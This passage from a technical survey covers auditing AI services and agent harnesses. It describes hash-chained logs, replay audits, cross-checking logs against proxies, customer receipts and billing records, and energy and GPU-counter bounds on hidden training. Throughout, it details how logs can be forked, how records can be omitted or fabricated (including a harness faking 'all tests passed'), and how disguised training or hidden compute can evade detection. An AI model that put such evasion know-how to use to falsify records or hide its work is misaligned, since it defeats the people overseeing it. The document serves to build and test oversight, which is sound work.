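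*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* uses it to decide which jobs to audit. For a job with receipt $R$, a public random value $\rho$ and an audit rate $p$, an auditor checks the job if

$$\frac{H(H(R) \parallel \rho)}{2^{256}} < p.$$

The full rule also hashes in a fixed label. The hash behaves like a random number below $2^{256}$, so the left side behaves like a random fraction between 0 and 1. With $p = 0.001$, the rule selects about one job in a thousand. The commitment signed before each job specifies which round of randomness will apply, and the source publishes that round's value only after the deadline for logging receipts, so nobody can predict the selection. Afterwards, anyone can recompute it to check that the operator did not audit less than it promised or spare certain machines.

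The scheme also needs a rule for missing receipts, because otherwise withholding a receipt would be the easiest way to avoid an audit. A job without a receipt goes into a dispute process instead of being treated as a job that wasn't selected. In an ordinary serving log, that process could start only if a customer noticed the missing receipt and complained.

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) builds and tests a system on this principle for fine-tuning services, where a client pays a provider to train an existing model further. The provider might skip some of the work and invent the records. During training, the provider commits to a record of every step, including the reported error and the size of the change to the model, and regularly saves the complete state of the run. It then seals the whole series of records. In the full design, the auditor acknowledges the seal, takes the next value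 from a public randomness source, and combines it with the final hash of the record chain to select which steps to check. For each step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier saved state, re-runs the training from there and compares the results with the sealed records. The design assumes that the provider can't prepare several seals and choose among them after seeing the random value.

The prototype drew its randomness locally after the seal instead of from a public source. Xia and colleagues used it to audit 100 training steps of a model with 7 billion parameters. They planted a false error report at step 19, a false report of the size of the change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. Of the ten steps drawn at random, the auditor's program accepted the first seven it checked, then rejected step 35 and stopped. The provider had reported a change of zero at that step, and the re-run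 gave about 0.085. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 rejected those too, and an honest run passed.

The prototype ranks the sealed records by how unusual their reported values are and takes most of its sample from the top 15%. In longer runs of 200 steps, this group contained 9 of 15 steps in which the provider had used the wrong learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the model), but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the ranking cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate cases and raised it by 38% for skipped updates. Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes in that comparison using the positions of the planted faults, which a real auditor would not know. An auditor who used the submitted records in a serving log to decide where to look could also miss faults, because the operator writes those records and can make them look ordinary.

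According to the paper, sealing "does not make submitted telemetry truthful". In ReplayAudit, the auditor repeats the work, which exposes records that were false from the start. The auditor can also notice a step that the provider left out, because each step begins from the state that the previous one produced. Most requests to an AI service don't depend on one another this way, so a provider can remove one without affecting the others. An auditor checking a serving log therefore still has to draw the sample from an outside list, even if the log is sealed.

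### Hashing all traffic at the data-centre boundary

In all of these designs, the party under audit runs the software that produces the commitments. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed using a separate device, a network tap, to produce them instead. One suitable place for the tap is just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, where requests and responses are in plain text. The tap would hash the contents of each group of network packets and send only the hashes to the auditor, over a dedicated optical fibre.

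The operator needs assurance that the device isn't leaking the operator's secrets or its customers' data, so a passive splitter on the fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the auditor receives. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else went out. Similar splitters let the auditor check the parts that the operator controls, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust.

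The operator stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires. When the auditor challenges a hash, the operator sends the corresponding data to a separate facility, which checks it without showing the plain text to the auditor. If the data centre encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted data, and the operator must also keep the keys.

This would reduce the exposure window to little more than the time a hash takes to travel down the fibre. It would also catch logging code that skips the old model's requests, because the device hashes those requests whether or not the operator logs them. The auditor would then use the hashes as the outside list from which to draw its sample.

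Changing the model version in a record would be harder to catch, since the traffic doesn't prove which model produced a response. Catching it would require re-running the request, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to a later stage of verification. The device would also miss any job that starts and finishes inside the data centre without sending anything out. The scheme depends on physical monitoring to ensure that no other connection exists. Cankaya and colleagues say their design still needs testing, and expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

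### Tampering tests on Agent Flight Recorder

The September 2026 *Agent Flight Recorder* tests show which layer of protection catches which kind of tampering. The researchers generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and attacked it at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the last and second-to-last events. They edited an event, deleted it, swapped it with another, or forked the log by creating a second log that begins the same way and then continues differently. They ran the attacks on plain logs and then added the protections one at a time. The table gives the number of positions at which the checking software detected each attack.

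| Attack | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle batches added | With published roots added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, because each event's hash is stored in the next event and the last event has none after it. Merkle batches caught these changes because the software had already sealed the last event's hash in its batch. No configuration raised a false alarm on an untouched log.

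The last row of the table matters most when the operator is untrusted. In the edit and delete tests, the chain broke because the attacker changed one event and left the later hashes as they were. An operator that rebuilds the chain and the batches from the altered event onwards produces a fork that is internally consistent. Only the roots published before the change exposed the forks, so an operator that publishes none of its hashes can pass every test.

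The researchers ran each attack once at each position, and the attacks were simple, so the perfect scores don't estimate how often the system would catch a real adversary. The tests do show that the checking software compares the right hashes and that a chain alone doesn't protect the newest record.

The tests also don't cover events that never reach the recorder, because the paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. With batches of 100, the operator in the running example would have up to about nine seconds to drop a record unnoticed before the root fixed the remaining records.

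### Records lost without any tampering

Even without tampering, software can lose far more records than the operator in the running example deletes. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a log that recorded the decisions of a control system for AI agents. The log was complete when one process wrote at a time, but processes writing to the same file at once interfered with one another's writes. Two processes lost 9.66% of the records, four lost 21.93% and eight lost 31.32%, and 12 lines were left broken.

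Jing fixed the fault by making each process lock the file, write its record in one piece and wait for the record to reach the disk. Losses then fell to zero in every repetition, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing also found that the software reading the log skipped broken lines without warning. An auditor's software could do the same, so it should count the lines it can't read.

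Heavy load can be even worse. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) stress-tested several existing systems for logging activity on Linux computers, which lost between 31% and 98% of their records. Their own system, Nitro, lost almost none under the same conditions, so losses on this scale are avoidable.

Streaming submission does not reveal records lost before the commitment. The batch hash covers only the surviving records, so the auditor receives a valid commitment to an incomplete log. Sequence numbers help if the service assigns each number before it tries to write the record, because a lost record then leaves a gap.

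If the operator in the running example had the two-process fault, it would accidentally lose about 96,600 records a day, or 9.66% of the total. If it also deleted the old model's 1,000 records, the share missing would rise to about 9.75%. In either case, an auditor comparing the log with an outside list would find about one request in ten missing and could not tell from that rate whether anyone had deleted records. The pattern of missing records would be more informative, because the fault should affect both models about equally, while the deletion would remove every old-model record. To see that pattern, the auditor would need an outside source that identifies the old model's requests, such as the auditor's own probe requests.

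Before accusing an operator with missing records of concealment, the auditor could ask how the logging software handles simultaneous writes and test it under a realistic load. But the auditor shouldn't let the operator keep using bad software as an excuse, because an operator that knows its log drops a tenth of its records could delete others and blame the software. An agreement can set limits on loss and delay in advance and treat exceeding them as a breach, whatever the cause.

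Certificate Transparency had such a breach in 2016. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, reported that Google's Aviator log had taken up to 26.2 hours to add new certificates, 2.2 hours more than its maximum merge delay. A few high-volume users had, without ill intent, submitted certificates faster than the log could process them, and a safeguard against flooding did not activate in time. The figures in the report add up to about 182,500 late entries.

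Participants then debated whether browsers should stop trusting a log over an honest failure. Ryan Sleevi of Google's Chrome team saw a case for zero tolerance, partly to avoid any appearance of favouring Google's own log. But he noted that the log had eventually added every certificate, so nobody could have used the delay to hide one for more than the extra 2.2 hours. Tom Ritter suggested allowing two or three such delays, but distrusting a log immediately if a bug left promised certificates out until somebody noticed. Ben Laurie, one of the system's designers, objected that a log flooded with valid submissions must either fall behind or reject some, and that the policy prohibited both. Sleevi disagreed, because the policy allowed some downtime. An AI operator in a surge of traffic would face much the same choice between logging late and refusing customers, and its agreement with the auditor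 should specify which is permitted.

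## Comparing the log with records other parties hold: controlled experiments

To find requests that an operator never logged, an auditor has to compare the log with an independent record. The most thorough experiment on such comparisons, *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools such as a file editor or a test runner. The software that passes messages between the model and its tools, called a harness, also writes the log. *Hearsay* tested whether someone who was not present at a run could check that log afterwards.

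### What agent software records about itself

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing similar. The other three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it and, in one case, also computes its checksum. A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company repeated the search, also found no independently checkable log, and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. The sample leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

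The researchers then tested whether a hash chain would have helped. They added one to aider, a coding assistant, and modified aider to write a false log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a statement the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because aider computed it over the false log. A comparison with an outside record flagged all 28 and raised no alarm on 28 honest aider logs. Zhao and colleagues cite the hash chain experiment alongside their proof that a sealed log may be incomplete.

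### A second record outside the harness

A harness can write anything in its log, but it has to call the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each of these points. A proxy that relayed all traffic between the harness and the model recorded every request and reply. A second recorder, on the computer, logged every process that started and every file that changed. Both wrote to a hash-chained ledger outside the harness's control, and a public service timestamped the ledger's latest row.

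A program then splits the log into entries, each of which is one piece of model text, one set of instructions to a tool, or one tool output. It runs two checks against the ledger. The *query* finds omissions by looking in the log for each ledger entry. The *reverse check* finds fabrications and rewrites by looking in the ledger for each log entry. Both checks match the text itself, so nobody has to judge whether an entry seems plausible.

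A harness also legitimately writes some text that the ledger doesn't contain in the same form, so the reverse check needs a list of exemptions. Dai and colleagues define each exemption by the structure of the log, not the wording of the text. They drafted one that recognised aider's error messages by their wording, but dropped it because an adversary could use the same wording in a fabrication.

### How many alterations the comparison found

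The researchers ran fourteen programming tasks twice in each of five harnesses, with at most seven minutes per run. They repeated the runs with models from two other companies. For the last company's model, they used only three of the harnesses at first. A script then copied each log that had suitable text and removed, changed or added one entry in the copy.

| Set of logs | False or altered logs flagged | Honest logs flagged by the reverse check |
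|---|---|---|
| aider, falsified as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out logs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| Rules fixed first, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Same rules, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The researchers had not used the held-out logs to write the rules for splitting a log into entries. The program read each altered log without access to the original, as an auditor would have to. It flagged 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. Three of the five missed fabrications duplicated text already in the ledger. The other two were in places the rules don't cover, such as the user's prompt.

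Before reading the held-out logs, Dai and colleagues had named three exemptions. With only those in force, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 honest logs (32%), which would make the method hard to use. One harness, SWE-agent, produced 27 of these. Most of the 37 false alarms had the same harmless cause. When a run ends, the harness logs the output of the last tool call but doesn't send it back to the model, so the output never passes through the proxy and the ledger has no copy. The researchers had named an exemption for this in one harness's logs and learned from the held-out logs that two other harnesses needed it too. After they extended the exemption and added a correction for aider's error messages, only one false alarm remained.

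That lower figure is probably an underestimate, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the logs they tested them on. They therefore ran another test with a third company's model, GPT-5.5, and published the rules and exemptions in their repository before the first run. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 honest logs, and the two checks together flagged 64 of 66 alterations. To test whether the rules were too lax to flag anything, the researchers also compared 199 honest logs with the ledgers of other runs, and the reverse check flagged all 199.

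With zero false alarms in 84 logs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5% (at 95% confidence, assuming the logs are independent). At that rate, an auditor receiving 1,000 honest logs a day would have about 35 false alarms to investigate. The exemptions also let through one of the two missed alterations, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run, where the reverse check doesn't look.

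The last row of the table depends on a correction the researchers made after the fact. For one harness, opencode, their preregistered scoring script could not read the exported logs properly and found only 3 of 8 omissions. Once they decoded the export, the same check found all 8. They did not change the rules, and they reported the original prediction as a miss.

A script with no information about the checks made all of these alterations. In a harder test, the researchers gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add to each of 100 logs one fabrication that would pass the checks, in two rounds of 50. The checks caught all 65 fabrications that used newly written text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the log, because the reverse check tested only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter version, in which a ledger entry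 can normally account for only one log entry, caught all 50 fabrications in the second round after a small repair. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from cline, another of the harnesses, while the original check flagged none of them.

### Readers who saw only the log

Many auditors would read the log themselves or have a language model read it. Dai and colleagues tested this on 115 altered logs from the first set of runs and their 115 originals, and never showed a reader the two versions together. Twenty people took part. Three of them judged each log, and the majority verdict counted.

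| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Honest logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations largely because it flagged logs readily, whether or not they had been altered. On the same 115 pairs, the mechanical checks flagged 98 alterations, or 85%, although in that test they had access to the original. Fifteen of the 17 misses were in SWE-agent logs, on which the researchers had run only the query.

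The alterations were fairly subtle. Before the test, the researchers repaired their script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Cruder alterations would be easier to catch, but an operator with time to prepare could make the same repairs. Even a more capable reader would have nothing to compare a carefully altered log with.

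The readers had particular trouble detecting omissions. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether each of the falsified aider logs was a faithful account. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. The invented statement about passing tests was easier to spot, because the log contained no output from any such run. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it in all 14 logs when asked whether they were faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the statement as the agent's own report in all 14.

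The three models that read the logs correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. But they overestimated how well their answers were supported, reporting that 87% to 96% of the passages they cited were backed by something other than the agent's own words, when a mechanical count put the share at 41% to 69%. So an auditor can use a model to understand a log, but should check whether the log is true by comparing it with another record. Also giving the models the ledger did not improve their answers about the fault. The researchers did not test whether a model with the ledger could find alterations.

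### Tool calls that SWE-agent lost

The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. If the model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept.

GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls in 28 runs, and 37 of the calls (9%), spread across 19 runs, were missing from the logs. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls together with others, 14 had an unacceptable argument, and the researchers could not explain the remaining two. The query, with its thresholds fixed in advance, flagged 15 of the 19 incomplete logs.

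Each of these logs reads as an orderly account, and every entry is true. Across 365 unaltered logs from all five harnesses, the comparison found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. An auditor who found such gaps in an operator's logs might suspect concealment. Here the auditor could also find the explanation in the ledger, which contains the rejection messages SWE-agent sent back to the model in the next request.

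### When the harness also deceives the model

A recorder on the model's traffic can accurately record false data. Dai and colleagues showed this by intercepting the output of a failing test and replacing it with a passing result before it reached the model or the log. The false result then went through the proxy, so the log and that part of the ledger agreed.

The recorder on the computer itself detected the deception because it had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes to show whether it succeeded. In 11 of 14 runs, the test failed and the software replaced the result. The exit code contradicted the log in all 11, and in none of the 14 control runs. The agent usually repaired the program, but in two runs the fault remained. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported both faults as unrepaired when it read only the log, but wrongly reported them as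 repaired when it also had the ledger.

The operator in the running example could likewise tell customers that answers from the old model version came from the new one, so that the customers' records would match a rewritten log.

### When the operator is the suspect

In these experiments, the harness is the component that might alter or withhold records. Dai and colleagues assume that the harness can't write to the ledger, that it can reach the model only through the proxy, and that whoever runs the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agents work, is honest. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, they enforced the assumptions about the harness by giving the two recorders separate database accounts and blocking every network route except the proxy. No connection by any other route succeeded. But the design doesn't stop whoever runs the sandbox from deleting rows from the ledger or switching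 off the rule that forbids deletion.

In an audit of an AI service, the owner is the party under suspicion. It could edit the log and the ledger to match, or send some requests around the proxy, so comparing the two would only show that the owner's records agree with each other.

Recording at a lower level of the machine doesn't solve this. *AgentSight* (2025) works from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, to observe an agent's encrypted traffic and its requests to the operating system. *Agent-Warden* (2026) uses the same technique to track the processes an agent starts and the files it touches, and explicitly assumes that the kernel and the hardware are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable when the concern is that the agent might misbehave, but an operator controls the kernel on its own machines.

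A copy held by another company would help. The provider of GPT-5.5 stores its own copies of calls to the model, and the researchers retrieved them for all 708 calls in the 84 runs. Every copy was identical to the ledger's, and both checks produced the same findings with the provider's copies. For the two harnesses that the researchers added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls, although all of those matched.

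Auditors can compare the log with the model provider's copies if one company runs the agent and another supplies the model. In the running example, the operator runs its own model, so it holds those copies itself, and the auditor has to use the customers' records instead.

### Reconciling a log with customers' receipts

Customers' records matter because other evidence tends to come from the operator. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines three methods for auditing the token counts that vendors use for billing. Because vendors hide the model and its workings, the auditor can only check a vendor's reports against other reports from the same vendor. In the most permissive setting, a vendor could overstate its hidden reasoning tokens by 1,469% on average without detection.

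A customer can count some tokens itself. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) checks gateways, companies that resell access to other companies' models, by counting tokens locally, comparing the count with the gateway's figure, and recalculating the price. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) also reads the account balance just before and after a batch of requests and compares the drop with the reported usage. According to the paper, a match shows that the reseller charges for the usage it reports, but not that the reported usage is accurate, since both numbers come from the reseller.

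Suppose a customer in the running example keeps a receipt for every answer, with the request's identifier, the time, the number of output tokens and a hash of the output. The auditor compares the receipts with the operator's log for the same minute.

| Request | Customer's receipt | Operator's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| req-41 | 10:02:14, 1,450 tokens, e07b… | 10:02:16, 1,450 tokens, e07b… | Match |
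| req-42 | 10:02:31, 600 tokens, 9d1c… | No record | Missing |
| req-43 | 10:02:47, 920 tokens, 55fa… | 10:02:49, 620 tokens, b310… | Changed |
| req-44 | No receipt | 10:02:57, 900 tokens, 7c2e… | Invented |

Both sets of records show three requests and 2,970 tokens, so an auditor who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong. The auditor has to match individual entries in both directions, because checking in only one direction would miss either req-42 or req-44. Without identifiers, the auditor would have to match entries by content, and req-43 would look like one missing record and one invented record.

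Some discrepancies are easier to prove than others. If the operator signed each receipt when it sent the answer, it can't deny req-42 or the original version of req-43. But the customer can't prove that it never sent req-44, because it might have lost the receipt. Requiring the customer to sign each request would settle that, since the operator would then have to produce the customer's signature for every record in its log.

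A computer can match every receipt against the log, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. If customers who account for half the traffic shared their receipts, and the operator had deleted 1,000 records without regard to customer, the auditor would find about 500 of the deletions.

### TokenProv and one-to-one matching

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a system that matches entries in this way for token bills. It is designed for a chain of companies in which a user authorises a task, an agent's harness generates calls to a model, a broker chooses a provider for each call, and the provider runs the call and reports the tokens. The user sees only an answer and a total.

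A dishonest broker could replace one genuine receipt with a second copy of another. Every receipt on the bill would have a valid signature and the amounts would add up, but the user would pay twice for one call, and the other call would be missing from the bill. An operator could do the same with a serving log by deleting a record and putting a copy of a genuine one in its place.

TokenProv prevents this with records that both sides of a transfer sign. When the broker passes a call to a provider, the broker signs a description of the call and the provider countersigns it. That countersignature is the provider's acceptance, and both companies keep a copy. Either can send its copy directly to the auditor, so the broker can't hide a call merely by leaving it off the bill. The auditor gathers the acceptances, counts the receipts on the bill for each call identifier $c$, and requires

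$$N(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the auditor has an acceptance for } c, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each call the provider accepted should have exactly one receipt, even if the call later failed and the user owes nothing for it. The auditor treats zero receipts as a missing receipt and two as a duplicate. A receipt without an acceptance counts as invented. The auditor also checks each charge against evidence of the computation and recalculates the total. If a party doesn't supply the required evidence by the deadline, the audit is incomplete and the bill doesn't pass.

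Du and colleagues tested TokenProv in 100 episodes of up to 16 attacks each. The attacker could re-sign the harness's and broker's records, and in some tests the provider's, and after each failure it learned which check had stopped it. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 false bills and accepted 100 honest ones. It added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request. A scheme that only verified the signature on each record accepted the first attack in every episode. A third scheme, which also checked the two-sided records and the match between calls and receipts, also rejected all 1,600, so those checks were probably responsible for most of TokenProv's rejections.

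In all of these attacks, somebody had kept the two-sided records out of the attacker's reach. Du and colleagues' proof depends on the same condition. It guarantees only that the bill is correct for the acceptances that reach the auditor, so it does not cover a call for which nobody submits an acceptance.

### Receipts from the services an agent uses

When an agent sends an email, queries a database or makes a payment, the request often goes to another company's service, which could confirm what happened. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol, Sello, in which that service signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt includes the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public Merkle-tree log. Neither the agent nor the company running it has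 the service's key, so neither can forge or alter a receipt.

Each receipt is therefore well protected, but the set of receipts may be incomplete. The owner finds receipts by asking the public log for all entries linked to the agent's access token. If the log has twenty and returns ten, all ten pass every cryptographic check, and the owner cannot tell that the others exist. This can happen without bad intent, for example if the search index is incomplete or the owner queries the wrong log. Figuera suggests having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, downloading the entire log and searching it locally, or publishing each receipt in several independent logs. The first version of Sello includes none of these remedies.

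Sello also produces no receipt when an agent acts without calling a participating service, so an empty result could mean that the agent was idle or that it acted elsewhere. Figuera puts adoption by services in 2026 at zero and says they have no particular reason to issue receipts unless regulators or payment systems require them. Figuera also proposes comparing receipts with the agent's own log, much as Dai and colleagues compare the ledger with the harness's log, but has not built this.

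An auditor can be sure that a receipt is missing if somebody fixed the list of expected receipts beforehand. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, committed to a list of 30 planned transactions before running an experiment in which AI agents bought and sold goods. When they withheld one of the final receipts, their verifier returned "inconclusive" on whether the results were complete, as they had predicted. One operator controlled all of the signing roles in this prototype, so it demonstrates the bookkeeping more than the signers' independence. An AI service can't list the requests it will receive, although an auditor can list the ones it plans to send.

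### Clock differences, retries and collusion

Honest records of the same events rarely agree perfectly. In the table above, the operator's clock runs two seconds ahead of the customer's. This doesn't matter if the auditor matches records by identifier, but the auditor couldn't match them reliably by time alone, because the service handles about 23 requests in two seconds. Clock differences can also put records in the wrong reporting period. Here, about 23 requests from just before midnight would appear in the operator's log for the next day. They would look like omissions on one day and fabrications on the next, so the auditor should search the neighbouring logs before counting either.

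A service can also set its clock dishonestly. If its signing key has been stolen, it might issue receipts dated before the theft. Sello therefore decides whether a withdrawn key was still valid by using the time the public log added the entry, not the date in the receipt.

Retries cause larger discrepancies. Suppose customers' software resends 5,000 of the day's 1,000,000 requests after a timeout, and the operator logs both attempts while the customer keeps one receipt. An honest log would then have 1,005,000 records. If the operator deletes 1,000 records of other requests, the log still has 4,000 more records than the customers have receipts, so comparing totals would not reveal the deletion. TokenProv avoids this problem by giving each retry a new identifier and linking it to the previous attempt. If a company only resends the same message, the original acceptance still applies. Zhu and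 Chang's verifier likewise discards repeated deliveries of a receipt but keeps genuine retries in order.

Sello uses a cruder rule, which treats receipts as one event if they have the same signing key, access token, action, input and output and fall within the same second. This removes some duplicates, but it would also merge two separate, identical actions that an agent performed in the same second. A dishonest service could get around the rule by changing the time, which it writes itself.

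No matching rule can detect concealment if the parties who hold the records agree to it. Du and colleagues tested this kind of collusion. When the broker and provider colluded, the harness still had a signed record that contradicted them, and the auditor rejected all 500 false bills. The auditor accepted all 500 cases in which the harness and broker together concealed a call, and all 500 in which the harness, broker and provider agreed on a false history.

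Some customers in the running example may prefer the old model, which gives them a reason to withhold their receipts. But the operator's machines will still have used electricity to answer their requests.

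## Checking the log against power and hardware measurements

Every request an AI service answers uses chip time, memory and electricity, whether or not the operator logs it. An auditor who can measure this use can therefore check whether the logged work accounts for it. The check doesn't depend on customers sharing their receipts, but it measures work in bulk, so it can reveal only large omissions.

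### The compute balance

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this check compute accounting. The auditor estimates how much computing a known data centre did, then checks that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. A convenient unit is the accelerator-hour (one AI chip used for one hour), which the industry already uses for billing.

Suppose the service in the running example has 100 accelerators, and each request occupies one of them for 7.2 seconds. The day's 1,000,000 requests then take 2,000 accelerator-hours. The table shows the balance for the day the operator deleted 1,000 records, and for a day when it also used ten accelerators around the clock to train an undeclared model.

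| Accelerator-hours | Deleted records only | Deleted records and hidden training |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Idle | 400 | 160 |
| Active | 2,000 | 2,240 |
| Explained by the 999,000 logged requests | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| Unexplained | 2 | 242 |

If the auditor could measure all of this exactly, both days would look suspicious. But suppose the estimate of the explained hours could be wrong by 5%, or about 100 hours. Two unexplained hours would fall within that error, while 242 would still need an explanation. The operator could leave out nearly 50,000 requests a day without the auditor detecting it from the balance. Measuring for longer reduces only errors that vary at random from day to day. Even if the whole 5% error were random, averaging it down to 0.1% would take 2,500 days.

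Most of the error is likely to come from converting the declared work into hours. Baker and colleagues suggest the formula

$$\text{hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}.$$

Operations are single arithmetic steps, and utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. The auditor should assume a high value, because an operator that runs its declared work more efficiently than the auditor assumed could use the spare hours for undeclared work. But a high assumption can make an honest operator look guilty. If the auditor assumes 50% and the operator achieves 40%, the declared work accounts for only 1,600 of the 2,000 active hours, leaving 400 unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest using a figure that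 operators can reach in practice, and helping them to reach it.

The balance also depends on who supplies the figures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's computing from peak speed, utilisation, active time and number of accelerators, and compare the total with the accelerator-hours they billed. The provider supplies both figures, so the comparison would miss a job that it left out of both sets of records. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators in China report their computing capacity every quarter, and provincial authorities inspect electricity and traffic meters. The meters provide some outside evidence, but the reports cover how much capacity exists, not what ran on it.

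### How much work an electricity meter can miss

Instead of counting hours, the auditor could estimate the number of operations from the electricity used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* works out how much hidden computing such an estimate would leave possible. The energy that a meter records over some period is

$$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0,$$

where $C_d$ and $C_h$ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, $r_d$ and $r_h$ are the energy each operation takes, and $E_0$ is overhead such as idle power and cooling. The auditor knows $E$ and takes $C_d$ from the declaration, but can only put limits on the rest.

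Those limits are wide. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, an operation in one standard number format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the data. An auditor who doesn't know the true figure has to accept any energy total up to what the declared work would use at 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the operations took only 1.10, the operator could have used the difference to power hidden work.

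The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a fraction $h$ of the chip's capacity, the most hidden work that the meter cannot exclude, as a multiple of that capacity, is

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,2.14h + 0.26,\; 2(1-h)\,\right].$$

The first term is the energy limit. Its slope of 2.14 is the gap of 1.09 picojoules divided by 0.51 picojoules, the lowest measured energy of a hidden operation. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about overhead. The second term is the capacity limit, with a factor of 2 because the chip can run a simpler number format at twice the speed. The two limits meet at $h = 0.42$, where both equal 1.16. So in the worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. This is an upper bound, and the hidden work reached 41% in an experiment that matched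 the energy of an honest and a dishonest run.

The bound falls to 0.34 if the auditor re-runs the declared work to measure its energy use and also knows the chip's clock speed. Without the clock speed, which nobody has a deployable way to check, the bound stays at about 1. If the auditor can also assume that hidden work uses as much energy as real language-model computation, the bound falls from 0.34 to 0.071, and a tighter limit on overhead brings it to 0.059. That is still 5.9% of capacity, about 70 times what the 1,000 deleted requests would use. These figures are for a single chip model, and the paper doesn't extend the bound to a data centre full of chips.

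### On-chip counters, read through the operator's software

Total energy doesn't show how power use varies over time, and that pattern differs between training a model and running it. Running a model, or inference, takes a forward pass through the model's layers. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's weights to improve it and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training then updates the weights.

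In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari tried to recognise training from nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. The counters include power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed, and they reveal nothing about the model or its data. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to large data-centre chips. The runs included training, inference, and other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier to judge whether a 30-second window of readings came from training.

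The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of the runs it had not seen. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs as training. Each time the researchers left a GPU model out of the classifier's training data, accuracy on that GPU model's undisguised runs was still above 99%.

False alarms would still be a problem. A GPU that ran only inference would produce about 88 false alarms a day if the 3.06% rate applied and the auditor judged each 30-second window separately. The auditor could raise the alarm threshold, but would then miss more training.

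Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguised training over five rounds, improving the disguises and the classifier in turn. They tested each family with a classifier trained on the other 19, which detected 92.2% of the disguised training on average. It detected between 43% and 87% of the hardest disguises, which were designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. It detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several GPUs, which is how developers train large models.

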